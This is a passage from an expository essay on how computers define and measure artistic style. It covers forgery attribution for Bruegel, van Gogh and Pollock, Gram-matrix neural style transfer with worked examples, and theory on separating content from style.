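Lyu and colleagues also applied the method to a *Madonna with Child* by the Italian Renaissance painter Perugino, who ran a workshop with many assistants. They compared its six faces and found that the three on the left were similar to each other (average distance 0.61) while the other three were not (1.79). They concluded that at least four people had painted the faces, which agrees with the views of some art historians. This evidence is weaker because there is no independent record of who painted what. The three similar faces also had the most patches, between 171 and 189 each, against 54 to 144 for the others. This distance tends to be larger when one of the clouds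 has few points, so the number of patches may explain part of the pattern.

### One statistic instead of 72

Hughes, Graham and Rockmore (2010), in *Quantification of artistic style through sparse coding analysis*, compared Bruegel's drawings with imitations using a single statistic. In sparse coding, a computer learns a set of small picture elements from patches of an artist's authentic drawings, chosen so that it can rebuild each patch by adding together only a few of them. The analyst then tries to rebuild patches of another drawing from the same set. If the elements suit Bruegel's way of drawing, each patch of a real Bruegel should need only a few. A patch of an imitation might need many more, because its lines curve or thicken in ways the set doesn't cover.

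According to Science News' *Teaching a computer to spot a bogus Bruegel*, the authentic drawings needed far fewer elements than the fakes, and the method separated the two groups more clearly than wavelets had. The method isn't infallible, but Rockmore told Physics World that such tests succeed "the vast majority of the time".

Dartmouth, the researchers' university, described the method as a way to quantify artistic style (2010). But Hughes told Science News that he could look at the drawings for an hour and still not say anything substantive about how the real ones differ from the fakes. He suggested that human vision may not be tuned to detect the difference. By Goodman's test of what a work displays, such a difference would probably not count as style unless somebody could learn to see it, though attribution doesn't depend on anybody seeing it.

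### Van Gogh's brushstrokes

*Rhythmic brushstrokes distinguish van Gogh from his contemporaries* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2012) sets van Gogh apart by a visible trait, his brushstrokes. Its program finds individual strokes by looking for their edges and dividing the picture into regions. The study analysed 45 digitised oil paintings by van Gogh, according to *Computational Beauty* (Spratt and Elgammal, 2014). The measurements covered the size, curvature and orientation of the strokes and how neighbouring strokes relate to each other, and art historians helped choose some of them.

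Van Gogh's strokes were regular in shape and tightly packed, giving his surfaces the repetitive, patterned look that Li and colleagues call rhythm. They also compared his paintings from Paris with later ones from Arles and Saint-Rémy. The traits that separated these two periods differed from those that separated him from other painters, so his distinctive traits also depend on which paintings his work is compared with.

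Finding strokes automatically is difficult, and no one has a record of exactly where van Gogh's strokes begin and end. *Computer-assisted analysis of painting brushstrokes* (2014) argues that programs based on edges sometimes split a single stroke because of subtle variations in the texture of the paint. It proposes a program that starts from scattered points and collects neighbouring pixels of similar brightness around each one. If the resulting patch is too big to be a stroke, the program makes its test of similarity stricter and tries again. It then fits an ellipse to the patch to measure the stroke's length, width and direction. The results were fairly close to those of people who measured the strokes by eye. If the method of Li and colleagues does make strokes too small, the comparison between painters could still hold, provided that the error is about the same for all of them. That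 is uncertain, because painters differ in how thickly they apply paint.

### The dispute over Pollock

Jackson Pollock made his best-known paintings by dripping and pouring paint onto canvas, so they have few ordinary brushstrokes to measure. In 1999 the physicist Richard Taylor and his colleagues argued that the paintings are fractals, patterns with similar structure at finer and finer scales.

In their test, called box counting, the analyst lays a grid of square boxes over the picture, counts the boxes that contain paint, and repeats this with smaller boxes. When the analyst halves the side of the boxes, a smooth line fills about twice as many of them and a solid area fills four times as many. A fractal falls in between. Each halving multiplies the number of filled boxes by 2 to the power D, where D is the fractal dimension, so a pattern with a dimension of 1.5 fills about 2.8 times as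 many.

Taylor's group reported that the dimension of Pollock's paintings rose steadily during his career. They also developed criteria that they said all his drip paintings meet. Jones-Smith, Mathur and Krauss (2007), in *Drip Paintings and Fractal Analysis*, list four:

- The painting has two fractal dimensions, a lower one for small boxes and a higher one for large boxes.
- The change from one to the other happens at a box size of more than 1 centimetre.
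- The counts lie very close to the fitted lines.
- In a painting with several colours, each colour layer meets these conditions, and so does the whole picture.

The criteria became commercially important when Alex Matter discovered a cache of about 25 paintings that might have been Pollocks. Taylor's group tested six, and none met the criteria.

In *Revisiting Pollock's Drip Paintings* (*Nature*, 2006), the physicists Katherine Jones-Smith and Harsh Mathur objected that the range of box sizes was too small to show that anything was a fractal. They also argued that the layers and the whole picture can't all be fractals. If two fractal layers overlap, the one with the higher dimension dominates at small box sizes and the other may matter more at large ones, so the combination doesn't follow a single rule. They showed that a crude drawing of their own, *Untitled 5*, had the fractal characteristics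 that supposedly marked a Pollock.

The 2007 paper tested the criteria on seven actual drip paintings, two of them by local artists whom the researchers had commissioned to imitate Pollock's technique.

| Painting | Maker | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Free Form* (1946) | Pollock | Passes under a relaxed test |
| *Untitled* (about 1950) | Pollock | Fails |
| *The Wooden Horse* (1948) | Pollock | Fails in two of six colour layers |
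| Matter painting resembling *Free Form* | Disputed | Passes under a relaxed test |
| Matter painting resembling *The Wooden Horse* | Disputed | Fails in two of six colour layers |
| Two commissioned paintings (2007) | Alexandra Ash and Michael Hallen | Both pass comfortably |

In the relaxed test, which Taylor's group had itself described, the scale at which the dimension changes is set in advance at more than 1 centimetre, so a painting can't fail that criterion.

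Two real Pollocks failed and two imitations passed, which refutes the claim that all of Pollock's drip paintings meet the criteria and nobody else's do. Pollocks may still meet them more often than other drip paintings, but seven paintings are too few to tell. The two groups may also disagree partly because they separated the colours differently. Jones-Smith and colleagues complained that Taylor's group hadn't published enough detail about its method for them to check theirs against it.

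Micolich and colleagues, on Taylor's side, replied in *Comment on "Drip Paintings and Fractal Analysis"* (2007) that they had never claimed the fractal signature proves a painting is a Pollock, or that its absence proves it isn't. They compared relying on it alone to trying to solve a complex crime with a single clue. Jones-Smith and her colleagues answered in 2008 that the earlier claims "have not been particularly modest", and that a test that fails to detect deliberate imitations isn't useful even as one clue among several.

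The second point is too strong as a general rule, because a clue can help without being decisive, but it does mean that Taylor's side has to show how often the clue leads to the right answer.

*Order-Fractal transition in abstract paintings* (2015) still calls the fractal dimension a rigorous measure of Pollock's work and holds that others have answered the objections to it. Meanwhile, researchers began to train networks that find distinguishing traits themselves instead of relying on ones an analyst has chosen. In 2024, *Using machine learning to distinguish between authentic and imitation Jackson Pollock poured paintings* described a network trained to tell real Pollocks from imitations tile by tile. Such a network learns from the imitations that researchers have collected, so it might still misclassify a forgery made with a new method.

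According to the same article, Pollock's paintings are hard to authenticate by other means. He bartered some of them, so a real one may have no surviving record of ownership. A film made about him at the height of his career also inspired many imitations, which are the same age as his paintings and use similar materials.

A shortage of known forgeries limits this kind of training for most artists. *Synthetic images aid the recognition of human-made art forgeries* (2023) uses computer-generated imitations to make up for this. *Verification of historical sketches via one-class learning on compact feature representations* (2026) instead trains only on authentic works, using a few interpretable measurements such as texture and the balance of fine and coarse detail.

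Researchers have also applied fractal analysis to van Gogh. USA Art News' *Scientists Think They've Found a New Way to Spot Fake Van Goghs* describes a French study that measured the fractal dimension of the paint surface in eight authenticated paintings, once for a single brushstroke and once for the whole picture. The researchers used these 16 values to judge two disputed works. The Pollock dispute suggests checking how many paintings by other artists fall within the same range.

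### Attributing a work and describing its look

The traits that identify an artist need not be visible to a viewer. The Bruegel imitations looked authentic to experts for a long time, but their measurements differed from those of genuine Bruegels. Jones-Smith and Mathur's crude drawing met the fractal criteria for a Pollock, though nobody would have mistaken it for one. A statistic can therefore be useful for authentication and still be a poor guide to whether two pictures look alike.

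Authentication covers two tasks: picking out an artist's work from a varied group and detecting forgeries. *Computational and Experimental Approaches to Visual Aesthetics* points out that the first is often easy, even for laypeople, whereas a forgery may differ from the real thing in ways that experts struggle to spot. A method that does one of these well may do the other badly.

Some measurements match what people see. Graham (2010) found that a measure of sparseness was among the statistics that most influenced people's judgements of how similar two paintings were. Van Gogh's rhythm is an even clearer example, because his tightly packed strokes give viewers the impression of a pattern.

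For the book cover in the style of a living painter, a wavelet test would probably show that the painter didn't make it, but nobody thinks the painter did. The painter's complaint is that the cover looks like their work, and the tiny mistakes that expose a forger don't answer it. So the traits the editor uses to tell artists apart must also be visible to the book's readers.

Recent work on brushstrokes has moved a little in this direction. In *Mapping the flow of painterly gesture*, Zhu, Chun and colleagues (2026) turn the direction of brush marks in Impressionist paintings into flowing lines, so that scholars and ordinary viewers can compare how the paint moves across different surfaces. They offer these images as aids to interpretation, and viewers still decide how similar two paintings are.

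## Style as texture statistics: the Gram matrix

The statistics that separated Bruegel's drawings from the imitations describe finished works and were not designed for making new ones. *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) presented statistics that a program can impose on a photograph to make it look roughly as if a particular artist had painted it. The paper demonstrated this by repainting a view of the Tübingen riverfront in the style of works by Turner, van Gogh, Munch, Picasso and Kandinsky.

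The technique, now called neural style transfer, contains a formal definition of style, under which two pictures share a style to the extent that their Gram matrices match. A Gram matrix is a table recording how strongly each pair of a network's features occurs together across an image.

### How the method works

The method uses VGG-19, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. Each layer has many filters, each of which responds to a particular visual pattern. Applying a filter across a picture gives a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the pattern appears at each position. Early layers respond to small details such as edges and spots of colour, and deeper ones to larger, more complex structures.

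Suppose a layer has N features and M positions, and Fᵢₖ is the strength of feature i at position k. The entry of the Gram matrix for features i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

Each entry in the Gram matrix is the product of two features' strengths at each position, summed over all positions. It is large when both features are strong in the same places.

The style loss measures how far the new picture's matrix G is from the artwork's matrix A:

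E = (1 / 4N²M²) × Σᵢⱼ (Gᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)²

This is the loss for one layer. *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), a fuller account by the same three researchers, averages this loss over five layers of increasing depth to get the total style loss, L_style.

The content loss compares the feature maps themselves, position by position, at one fairly deep layer. If P holds the photograph's feature maps at that layer,

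L_content = ½ × Σᵢₖ (Fᵢₖ − Pᵢₖ)²

The program then looks for a picture that makes a weighted sum of the two losses as small as possible:

L_total = α × L_content + β × L_style

It does this in four steps:

1. Pass the artwork through the network and store its Gram matrices. Pass the photograph through and store its feature maps.
2. Start with a picture of random noise, pass it through the network and calculate the total loss.
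3. Work out how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, and change all the pixels in the direction that lowers it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, always with the latest picture, until the loss stops falling noticeably.

The network stays the same while only the pixels change. In 2016, generating a 512 × 512 pixel picture could take up to an hour.

Usually no picture matches both the content of the photograph and the style of the painting perfectly, so the ratio of α to β sets a compromise. At 1 to 10,000, the result is a texture made from the painting, with hardly any of the photograph left. At 1 to 10, the photograph is easy to recognise but the style is weak. Gatys and colleagues adjusted the ratio for each artwork, and gave content about six times as much weight relative to style for Munch's *The Scream* as for van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. They counted a transfer as successful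 if the result "looks like" the artwork while showing the objects in the photograph, and admitted that this criterion was not mathematically precise. Their formula measures how far apart two pictures are, but a person still has to decide whether the match is close enough.

### An example with four positions

Suppose a layer has only two features, one responding to thick strokes and the other to yellow, and a picture has only four positions.

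| Position | Thick stroke | Yellow | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top left | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The entry for thick strokes and yellow is the sum of the last column, 8. The entry for thick strokes paired with themselves is 4 + 0 + 1 + 9 = 14, and for yellow with itself it is 1 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 5. The Gram matrix is therefore

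| | Thick stroke | Yellow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thick stroke | 14 | 8 |
| Yellow | 8 | 5 |

Now shuffle the positions by reversing their order, so that whatever was at the bottom right moves to the top left, and so on.

| Position | Thick stroke | Yellow | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top left | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Top right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 1 | 2 |

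The products are the same numbers in a different order, so they still add up to 8, and the other entries don't change either. The style loss between the two pictures is 0, although the content loss is 3. Any other shuffle would also leave the matrix unchanged, so style under this definition doesn't depend on where things are in the picture.

The Gram matrix does register which features occur together. Suppose the strokes stay where they were in the first picture and only the yellow moves, so its values from top left to bottom right are now 0, 2, 1 and 0. There is as much yellow as before, but most of it is now where the strokes are thin or absent. The matrix entry for strokes and yellow drops from 8 to 1, and the style loss is (7² + 7²) / 256, or about 0.38.

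The parts of a real picture can't be rearranged quite so freely without changing its Gram matrices, because a filter in a deep layer responds to a large area at once. Moving an eye to the chin changes the filter's response there, while moving a whole head to another corner of the canvas mostly changes responses along the head's edges. When the Tübingen group rebuilt an ordinary photograph from Gram matrices alone, the result kept local structure but lost the overall arrangement, and the intact areas grew as the group added deeper layers.

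Calculating separate Gram matrices for parts of an image restores some information about its layout. *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026) uses Gram matrices to recognise weather in photographs, and adds local ones because fog can be thicker in one part of a scene than in another. In the example, a separate matrix for the top half would change after the shuffle, from entries of 4, 2 and 1 to 10, 6 and 4. But the more local the matrices are, the more a comparison based on them favours new pictures that place things where the original did, which is closer to copying a composition than to sharing a style.

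### A definition borrowed from the study of texture

The Tübingen group first used the matrix to describe textures, in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015). A texture repeats similar elements with some random variation and looks much the same all over, so a description of it should ignore position. Describing a painting the same way requires the substantial assumption that position can be ignored there too.

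The idea of describing textures by statistics goes back to the vision scientist Béla Julesz, who asked in 1962 whether image statistics could predict which textures people can tell apart at a glance. First-order statistics record how common each brightness is. Second-order statistics record how often two pixels a given distance and direction apart have a given pair of brightnesses. In 1973 Julesz and his colleagues conjectured that people can't tell textures apart at a glance if they match in both, but the group had found counterexamples by 1978.

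Yellott (1993), in *Implications of triple correlation uniqueness for texture statistics and the Julesz conjecture*, found that the best-known counterexamples to the conjecture were flawed because their statistics matched only on average, over many samples from the same random process, and differed between individual pictures. He then constructed pairs of pictures that had exactly the same second-order statistics but still appeared easy to tell apart, so the conjecture does seem to be false. He also proved that third-order statistics, which involve three pixels at a time, determine any finite picture completely, except for a shift of the whole picture.

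If style is defined by a list of statistics, pictures that look quite different will count as sharing a style when the list is too short, and only a copy of a painting will match it when the list is too long.

Portilla and Simoncelli (2000), in *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, looked for a list of statistics of the right length. Their model describes a texture by 710 numbers, most of them correlations between wavelet responses at neighbouring positions, directions and scales. To test it, they measured an example texture, adjusted random noise until it had the same 710 numbers, and compared the two by eye. If they look different, the list is almost certainly missing something, but a good match on many textures is only evidence in its favour. They also removed each of four groups of statistics in turn, and each time the model failed on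 some texture. The Kirsches proposed much the same test for their grammar of Diebenkorn's paintings.

Gatys and colleagues kept this test but replaced the hand-picked statistics with a single kind, the Gram matrix of features that a network had learned. Their largest model used about 852,000 numbers, more than the 786,432 colour values in a 512 × 512 pixel picture. Yet a version with 177,000 was almost as good, and they could cut the total to about 10,000 with little visible effect. The model failed on very regular structures such as brick walls, where people notice exact placement. It also failed completely when the network had random weights instead of trained ones. Whether two textures, and so two styles, count as the same therefore depends on what the network learned from photographs of objects.

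The features the network learned may not match the ones people use. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,640 images of textures that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as "striped" and "woven". A program grouped the images by their Gram matrices, using 12 different networks. Perfect agreement with the human classes would have scored about 5.5 bits, and the best networks reached about 2.7. Networks that better predicted how brains respond to images did no better. This is probably a harsh test, since the program had to find the groups without any labelled examples, and a texture can be both striped and woven. The images were also not paintings. Still, the Gram matrix seems to be a fairly rough guide to which textures people consider alike.

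### What matching the matrices amounts to

The Tübingen papers showed that the matrices work but didn't fully explain why. *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) explained this by treating each position in a picture as one sample, made up of the values of all the features there. The first picture in the example has four samples: (2, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 2). The paper proved that matching Gram matrices is the same as making the samples from two pictures similar as a group, regardless of each sample's position.

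The proof uses maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of samples. It needs a kernel, which is a formula for how similar two samples are, and the kernel here is the second-order polynomial

k(x, y) = (x · y)²

The similarity between two samples is calculated by multiplying their matching feature values, adding the products and squaring the sum. The squared discrepancy between two pictures is the average similarity within the first, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. It is zero when the two pictures contain the same mix of samples.

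Squaring the entries of the Gram matrix and adding them gives the same sums as k. In the example, k adds up to 349 over all 16 ordered pairs of positions, and the four squared entries give 14² + 8² + 8² + 5² = 349. The same holds for the terms that compare two pictures, so the style loss at a layer is the squared discrepancy divided by 4N².

On this reading, an artwork's style is the collection of features at every position in the picture, regardless of their arrangement, and the second-order kernel is one way to compare two such collections. Li and colleagues also tried others, including a linear kernel, x · y, which compares only the average value of each feature. They judged by eye that it did about as well as the Gram matrix, though it tended to produce thicker strokes in the deeper layers. They concluded that the pairwise products of features aren't essential.

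Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, built a much faster method on the same idea. They represent style by the mean and standard deviation of each feature over the picture. If x is a feature map from the photograph and y is the matching one from the artwork,

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) × (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Suppose the photograph's values for thick strokes are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the artwork's have mean 5 and standard deviation 2. The formula turns the photograph's values into 3, 3, 7 and 7. The last two positions still have the strongest response, so the layout survives, but there is now as much thick stroke overall as in the artwork. A second network turns the adjusted features back into a picture in one pass, nearly a thousand times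 faster than the original method. Huang and Belongie judged the results competitive with it for many images and slightly worse for some.

The saving in numbers is large too. Over the four layers they used, means and standard deviations come to 1,920 numbers, while the Gram matrices would have 174,560 distinct entries. But the two definitions can disagree about the same pictures:

| Change to a picture | Gram matrix | Mean and standard deviation |
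| --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow moves off the thick strokes (yellow values 1, 0, 0, 2 become 0, 2, 1, 0) | Changes | Stay the same |
| An even wash becomes one strong patch (one feature's values 2, 2, 2, 2 become 4, 0, 0, 0) | Stays the same, since both sets of squares add up to 16 | Change |

The second row shows a known weakness of the Gram matrix. *Neural Style Transfer* (2017), a review of the field, identifies this weakness as the main reason the original method can be unstable. The first row probably matters less in practice than it seems to here, because a network with hundreds of features is likely to have one that responds directly to thick yellow strokes, and that feature's mean would fall.

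*Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) points out that the Gram matrix's squared kernel also can't distinguish a set of feature values from the same values with their signs reversed. VGG-19's features are never negative, so this hardly affects the original method. But it may help explain why the method works much worse on a version of the network that shifts every feature to an average of zero.

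### What it captures and what it misses

The Gram matrix captures palette and paint handling well. A photograph matched to *The Starry Night* takes on van Gogh's blues and yellows and his short, packed strokes, the same repetitive marks that earlier researchers measured one by one. But the matrix also captures some of the subject. Gatys and colleagues noted that nobody can render a picture in the style of *The Starry Night* without including something that resembles the stars.

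The deeper matrices carry much information about what a picture shows. In the texture paper, a simple classifier given only the Gram matrix of the network's last pooling layer had the right object among its top five guesses 87.7 per cent of the time, against 88.6 per cent for the full network. A dog's fur, eyes and nose may be enough to identify the dog even when they are in the wrong places. The matrix therefore discards layout but not subject matter, which is a separate problem for anyone trying to remove content from style.

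Composition is the clearest example of what a Gram matrix loses. The Gram matrices of Mondrian's *Composition with Lines* would reflect its short black bars on a pale ground, but would barely capture that the bars near the top are shorter.

The matrix also captures little of how an artist distorts figures. Modigliani's long faces and necks are as personal as his colours, but style transfer from one of his portraits leaves a photographed sitter with ordinary proportions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Geometric Style Transfer*, argue that texture is only part of style, and perhaps not the larger part. People recognise ancient Egyptian art in painting, relief and sculpture, despite their different surfaces, because the figures hold the same unnatural poses. Liu and Li's program first warps the photograph to fit the shapes in the artwork, then transfers the texture. In their user studies,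 people tended to find the warped results closer to the artwork. Kim, Kolkin and colleagues (2020), in *Deformable Style Transfer*, criticise earlier methods for the same reason and also change shape and texture together. Both programs work by stretching an existing photograph, so they can imitate an artist's long necks but not the artist's choice of sitter.

The method doesn't choose the subject, since the user supplies the photograph. If a photograph of a motorway junction were matched to a Corot landscape, the result would probably have soft greens and feathery brushwork but would still show a motorway junction. On Hopkins and Riggle's account, the quiet countryside is part of what made the original landscape a Corot.

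For the disputed book cover, the style loss would respond to the painter's palette and paint texture. It would capture little of how the painter draws hands, and it couldn't reliably show whether an empty room at dusk is typical of the painter. It also compares the cover with only one painting at a time. Work by other painters with similar colours and brushwork might score equally well, so the editor would need a reference set here too.

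### What has replaced it

By 2026, few people make a picture in a given style by adjusting its pixels to match Gram matrices. Faster networks replaced this method, followed by diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, usually guided by a text prompt. Zhang and Tang (2025) trace this development over a decade in *Style Transfer*. Image-editing models such as Qwen-Image-Edit now restyle a picture from written instructions, though *Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds* (2026) argues that words describe a visual style ambiguously and give little control over how strongly it is applied.

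Users can also show the model examples. Some methods fine-tune it on a handful of works, while Textual Inversion leaves the model unchanged and learns a new "word" that stands for the style. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Through Van Gogh's Eyes*, find both approaches too narrow because they tend to memorise a few dominant patterns. The researchers also say that prompting with an artist's name tends to reproduce a few famous works. They instead train a small add-on to a diffusion model on hundreds of works by one artist, all captioned "A painting", so that the add-on has to learn the style from the pictures rather than from the artist's name. Training on hundreds of works comes closer to capturing individual style than using a single canvas, though the method still begins from a content image that the user supplies.

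Some newer systems still use the Gram matrix. *CoCoDiff* (2026), a diffusion method, uses it as one of its objectives and recommends it for describing style regardless of a picture's content. But *StyleJudge* (2026), which proposes an automatic evaluator for style transfer, says that Gram-based losses capture only surface statistics or confuse style with matching content. It adds that reliable evaluation becomes more urgent as generators improve.

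Most of the newer methods don't define style explicitly. An add-on trained on hundreds of paintings has captured something about the painter, but it doesn't give the editor a number for how close the cover is to the painter's style. The Gram matrix can be used to calculate one, but a generator that learned to draw hands the way the painter does might not score any better.

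## Style as what is left when content is removed

The Gram matrix discards a picture's layout but keeps much of its subject. A more direct approach assumes that two separate factors, content and style, produce every picture, and tries to recover each. Style is then whatever remains after a program has accounted for the content. Typefaces suit this idea because readers agree that the letter is the content and the font is the style.

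### Letters in different typefaces

Tenenbaum and Freeman (2000), in *Separating Style and Content with Bilinear Models*, gave each letter c a short list of numbers bᶜ and each font s a table of numbers Aˢ. Multiplying the list by the table gives the drawing of that letter in that font:

yˢᶜ = Aˢ bᶜ

The model is bilinear, meaning that the drawing changes in proportion to the numbers describing the letter when the font is fixed, and in proportion to the numbers describing the font when the letter is fixed.

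Suppose we describe each letter by its numbers of upright and horizontal strokes, so that L is (1, 1), H is (2, 1) and E is (1, 3). In a new font, L uses 4 units of ink for uprights and 3 for horizontals, while H uses 8 and 3. The font therefore uses 4 units per upright and 3 per horizontal. Without seeing its E, we can predict that the letter will use 4 units for the upright and 9 for the horizontals.

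In the real experiment, the program had to work out the numbers for each letter itself. It learned from 62 characters in each of five fonts, then saw a sixth font, Monaco, without the capitals A to I. Tenenbaum and Freeman described each character by how far 1,444 particles of ink would have to move to form it, because averaging two letters pixel by pixel just overlays them.

A full table for Monaco had 173,280 entries, far too many to estimate from 53 characters, and the letters it produced were unrecognisable. A blend of the five known fonts needed five numbers and produced legible letters that didn't look like Monaco. A compromise between the two produced the letters A to I in roughly the right shapes, with Monaco's upright posture and thin, even strokes. Tenenbaum and Freeman chose the compromise and judged the results by eye.

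"Separating Style and Content with Bilinear Models" uses "style" and "content" for any two independent factors behind a set of observations. For example, it models the same photographs of faces twice, first with head pose as the style, then with the person's identity as the style. The mathematics works either way, so someone has to choose which factor to call style.

### Why the pictures alone are not enough

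Tenenbaum and Freeman trained their program on examples labelled by font and letter. Paintings have no agreed list of possible contents, so a program that could learn to separate style from content using unlabelled pictures would be useful.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee recovering the independent factors that generated a set of pictures from the pictures alone. If there are two or more such factors, there are infinitely many ways to mix them into new factors that each depend on all the old ones but together have exactly the same probability distribution. A generator could start from the mixed factors, undo the mixing and then draw the pictures. It would produce the same pictures equally often, so no one could tell from them which factors were the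 original ones.

Rotating a two-dimensional bell-shaped distribution shows how this works. Imagine a collection of paintings that vary in only two ways, how rural the scene is (x) and how loose the brushwork is (y). The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If we plot every painting as a point, the density of points is

p(x, y) = (1/2π) e^(−(x² + y²)/2)

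This depends only on the distance from the centre, so the cloud of points is perfectly round. Now turn it by 45 degrees, which gives each painting the new coordinates

u = (x − y)/√2 and v = (x + y)/√2

Since u² + v² = x² + y², the density has the same formula in u and v. The new factors are also independent, with the same bell curves.

| Painting | x (rural) | y (loose) | u | v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
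| Loosely painted field | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Tightly painted field | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Loosely painted street | −1 | 1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Tightly painted street | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

Two programs can account for the collection equally well but differ on which pictures share a style. A program that takes x as content and y as style gives the two loosely painted pictures the same style, as we would expect. A program that takes u as content and v as style gives the same style to the tightly painted field and the loosely painted street.

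The theorem also applies to factors that don't follow a bell curve. For these, the proof converts each factor to a percentile, then to the matching point on a bell curve, rotates the results, and reverses the conversions.

The result rules out a guarantee of success, but a method might still succeed if its built-in assumptions suit real pictures. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images. The settings and the random starting point seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the models that had separated the factors well without using labels.

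### Recovering content from pairs of pictures

A program can do better if someone tells it which changes leave the content alone. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied programs that learn from pairs, each made up of a picture and an altered copy. The two have the same content c, but the style s may differ. The program looks for a function g that turns pictures into lists of numbers and makes this quantity as small as possible:

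E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

Here x is the picture and x̃ is its altered copy. The first term is the average squared difference between their lists. With that term alone, the program could give every picture the same list, so the second term rewards entropy, a measure of how spread out the lists are.

According to the theorem, the best g records all the information about content and nothing else. It recovers content only up to relabelling, so its numbers may differ from the original factors, but it never gives two different contents the same label. In the example, the loosely painted field and the tightly painted field would form a pair. Both have an x value of 1, but u changes from 0 to 1.41, so u can't be the content.

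The proof assumes that the factors determine the picture smoothly and can be recovered from it, that every combination of content and style is possible, and that each style factor has some chance of changing. The program must also be given how many numbers describe the content. But style may depend on content, which makes the theorem more realistic for art than one that requires independent factors.

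That dependence makes it harder to find style by removing content. In a simulation, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict 7 per cent of the variation in style from the recovered content when the two were independent, and 80 per cent when style depended on content. If Corot's soft greens mostly appear with his quiet fields, removing everything we could predict from the fields would also remove much of his style.

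### The choice of changes

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also trained networks on computer-generated pictures of objects such as a teapot and a hare, using different kinds of altered copies of each picture. They then scored how well the learned content recorded each property of the scene, with 1 being perfect.

| Change to the copies | Background colour | Object's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distorting the colours | 0.01 | 0.61 |
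| Cropping, with large crops | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Background colour is style in the first row and content in the second, although the original pictures are the same. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that the choice of changes implicitly defines content and style.

It can be hard to choose changes that do only what we intend. Rotating the image, for example, also moved the object. None of the changes was meant to affect the kind of object shown, yet a classifier could identify the kind of object from the learned content only 42 per cent of the time after colour distortion and 28 per cent after large crops. With both changes together, it could do so 97 per cent of the time.

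The same method gives a definition of style for paintings. Someone chooses a set of changes, content is whatever all of them leave alone, and style is whatever at least one of them can alter. For the painter whose work the book cover resembles, three reasonable choices give three different answers:

| What may change | Content | Style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the colours | The room, the composition and the drawing of the hands | The palette |
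| The painter, while the scene stays the same | The empty room at dusk | The palette, the brushwork and the drawing of the hands |
| The picture, while the painter stays the same | Whatever all the painter's pictures share | Whatever varies between them |

In the last row, what Schapiro would call the painter's style is in the content column. The same reversal occurs with Tenenbaum and Freeman's faces. We could swap the labels, but no theorem determines which row to use.

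### Two results from 2026

*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) separates content from style without pairs of paintings that differ only in style, which are rare. The method uses groups of pictures instead, and treats what the groups share as content and what is specific to each group as style. It assumes that the groups differ enough in style, and that a small change in content and a small change in style alter the picture in perpendicular directions. That is, if we list how much each change alters every pixel, multiply the matching entries and add the products, we get zero. Under these conditions the method recovers both content and style up to relabelling, even if style depends on content.

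If the directions are only roughly perpendicular, the method still recovers the content, but traces of it may remain in the learned style. This could matter for an artist like Modigliani, because painting a neck longer changes many of the same pixels in the same way as choosing a sitter with a longer neck. These two changes are therefore far from perpendicular.

Researchers can also sort the pictures into groups instead of choosing the changes. Timilsina and colleagues give the example of male and female faces, treating facial expression as content and the features specific to men or women as style, though few portrait painters would use the words that way.

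The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues recovers content as a block, and different aspects of it can still be mixed together, as x and y were in u and v. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) tries to separate them. The rotation went unnoticed because x and y varied equally. If x had a variance of 1 and y a variance of 3, u and v would have a covariance of (1 − 3)/2 = −1, so they would no longer be independent. Rescaling the factors could hide a fixed difference like this one, so Smith varies the ratio of the variances from picture to picture and records how strongly each picture's copies vary. The method recovered the factors almost perfectly in synthetic data and did better than the alternatives on images of simple shapes. But the person who designs the variations decides which factors the program can separate, so separating the factors requires more human choices than recovering content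 as a block.

### Sunflowers and dancers

Goodman's argument that subject matter can belong to a style is hard to fit into a model that treats style and content as separate factors. Van Gogh, for example, wrote to Paul Gauguin on 21 January 1889 that Jeannin had the peony and Quost the hollyhock, but "I indeed, before others, have taken the sunflower". The next day he told his brother Theo that he had it "in a way", and that Gauguin had said of his sunflower paintings, "that's... the flower".

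If the changes swap the painter and keep the scene, the sunflower is content. If they keep the painter and swap the picture, the sunflower isn't a constant trait, since van Gogh also painted his bedroom and baskets of oranges. Neither choice makes the sunflower part of his style, though many people would recognise him by it. He stands out because he painted sunflowers more memorably, and probably more often, than his contemporaries did, and a model that identifies style by what stays the same will miss this.

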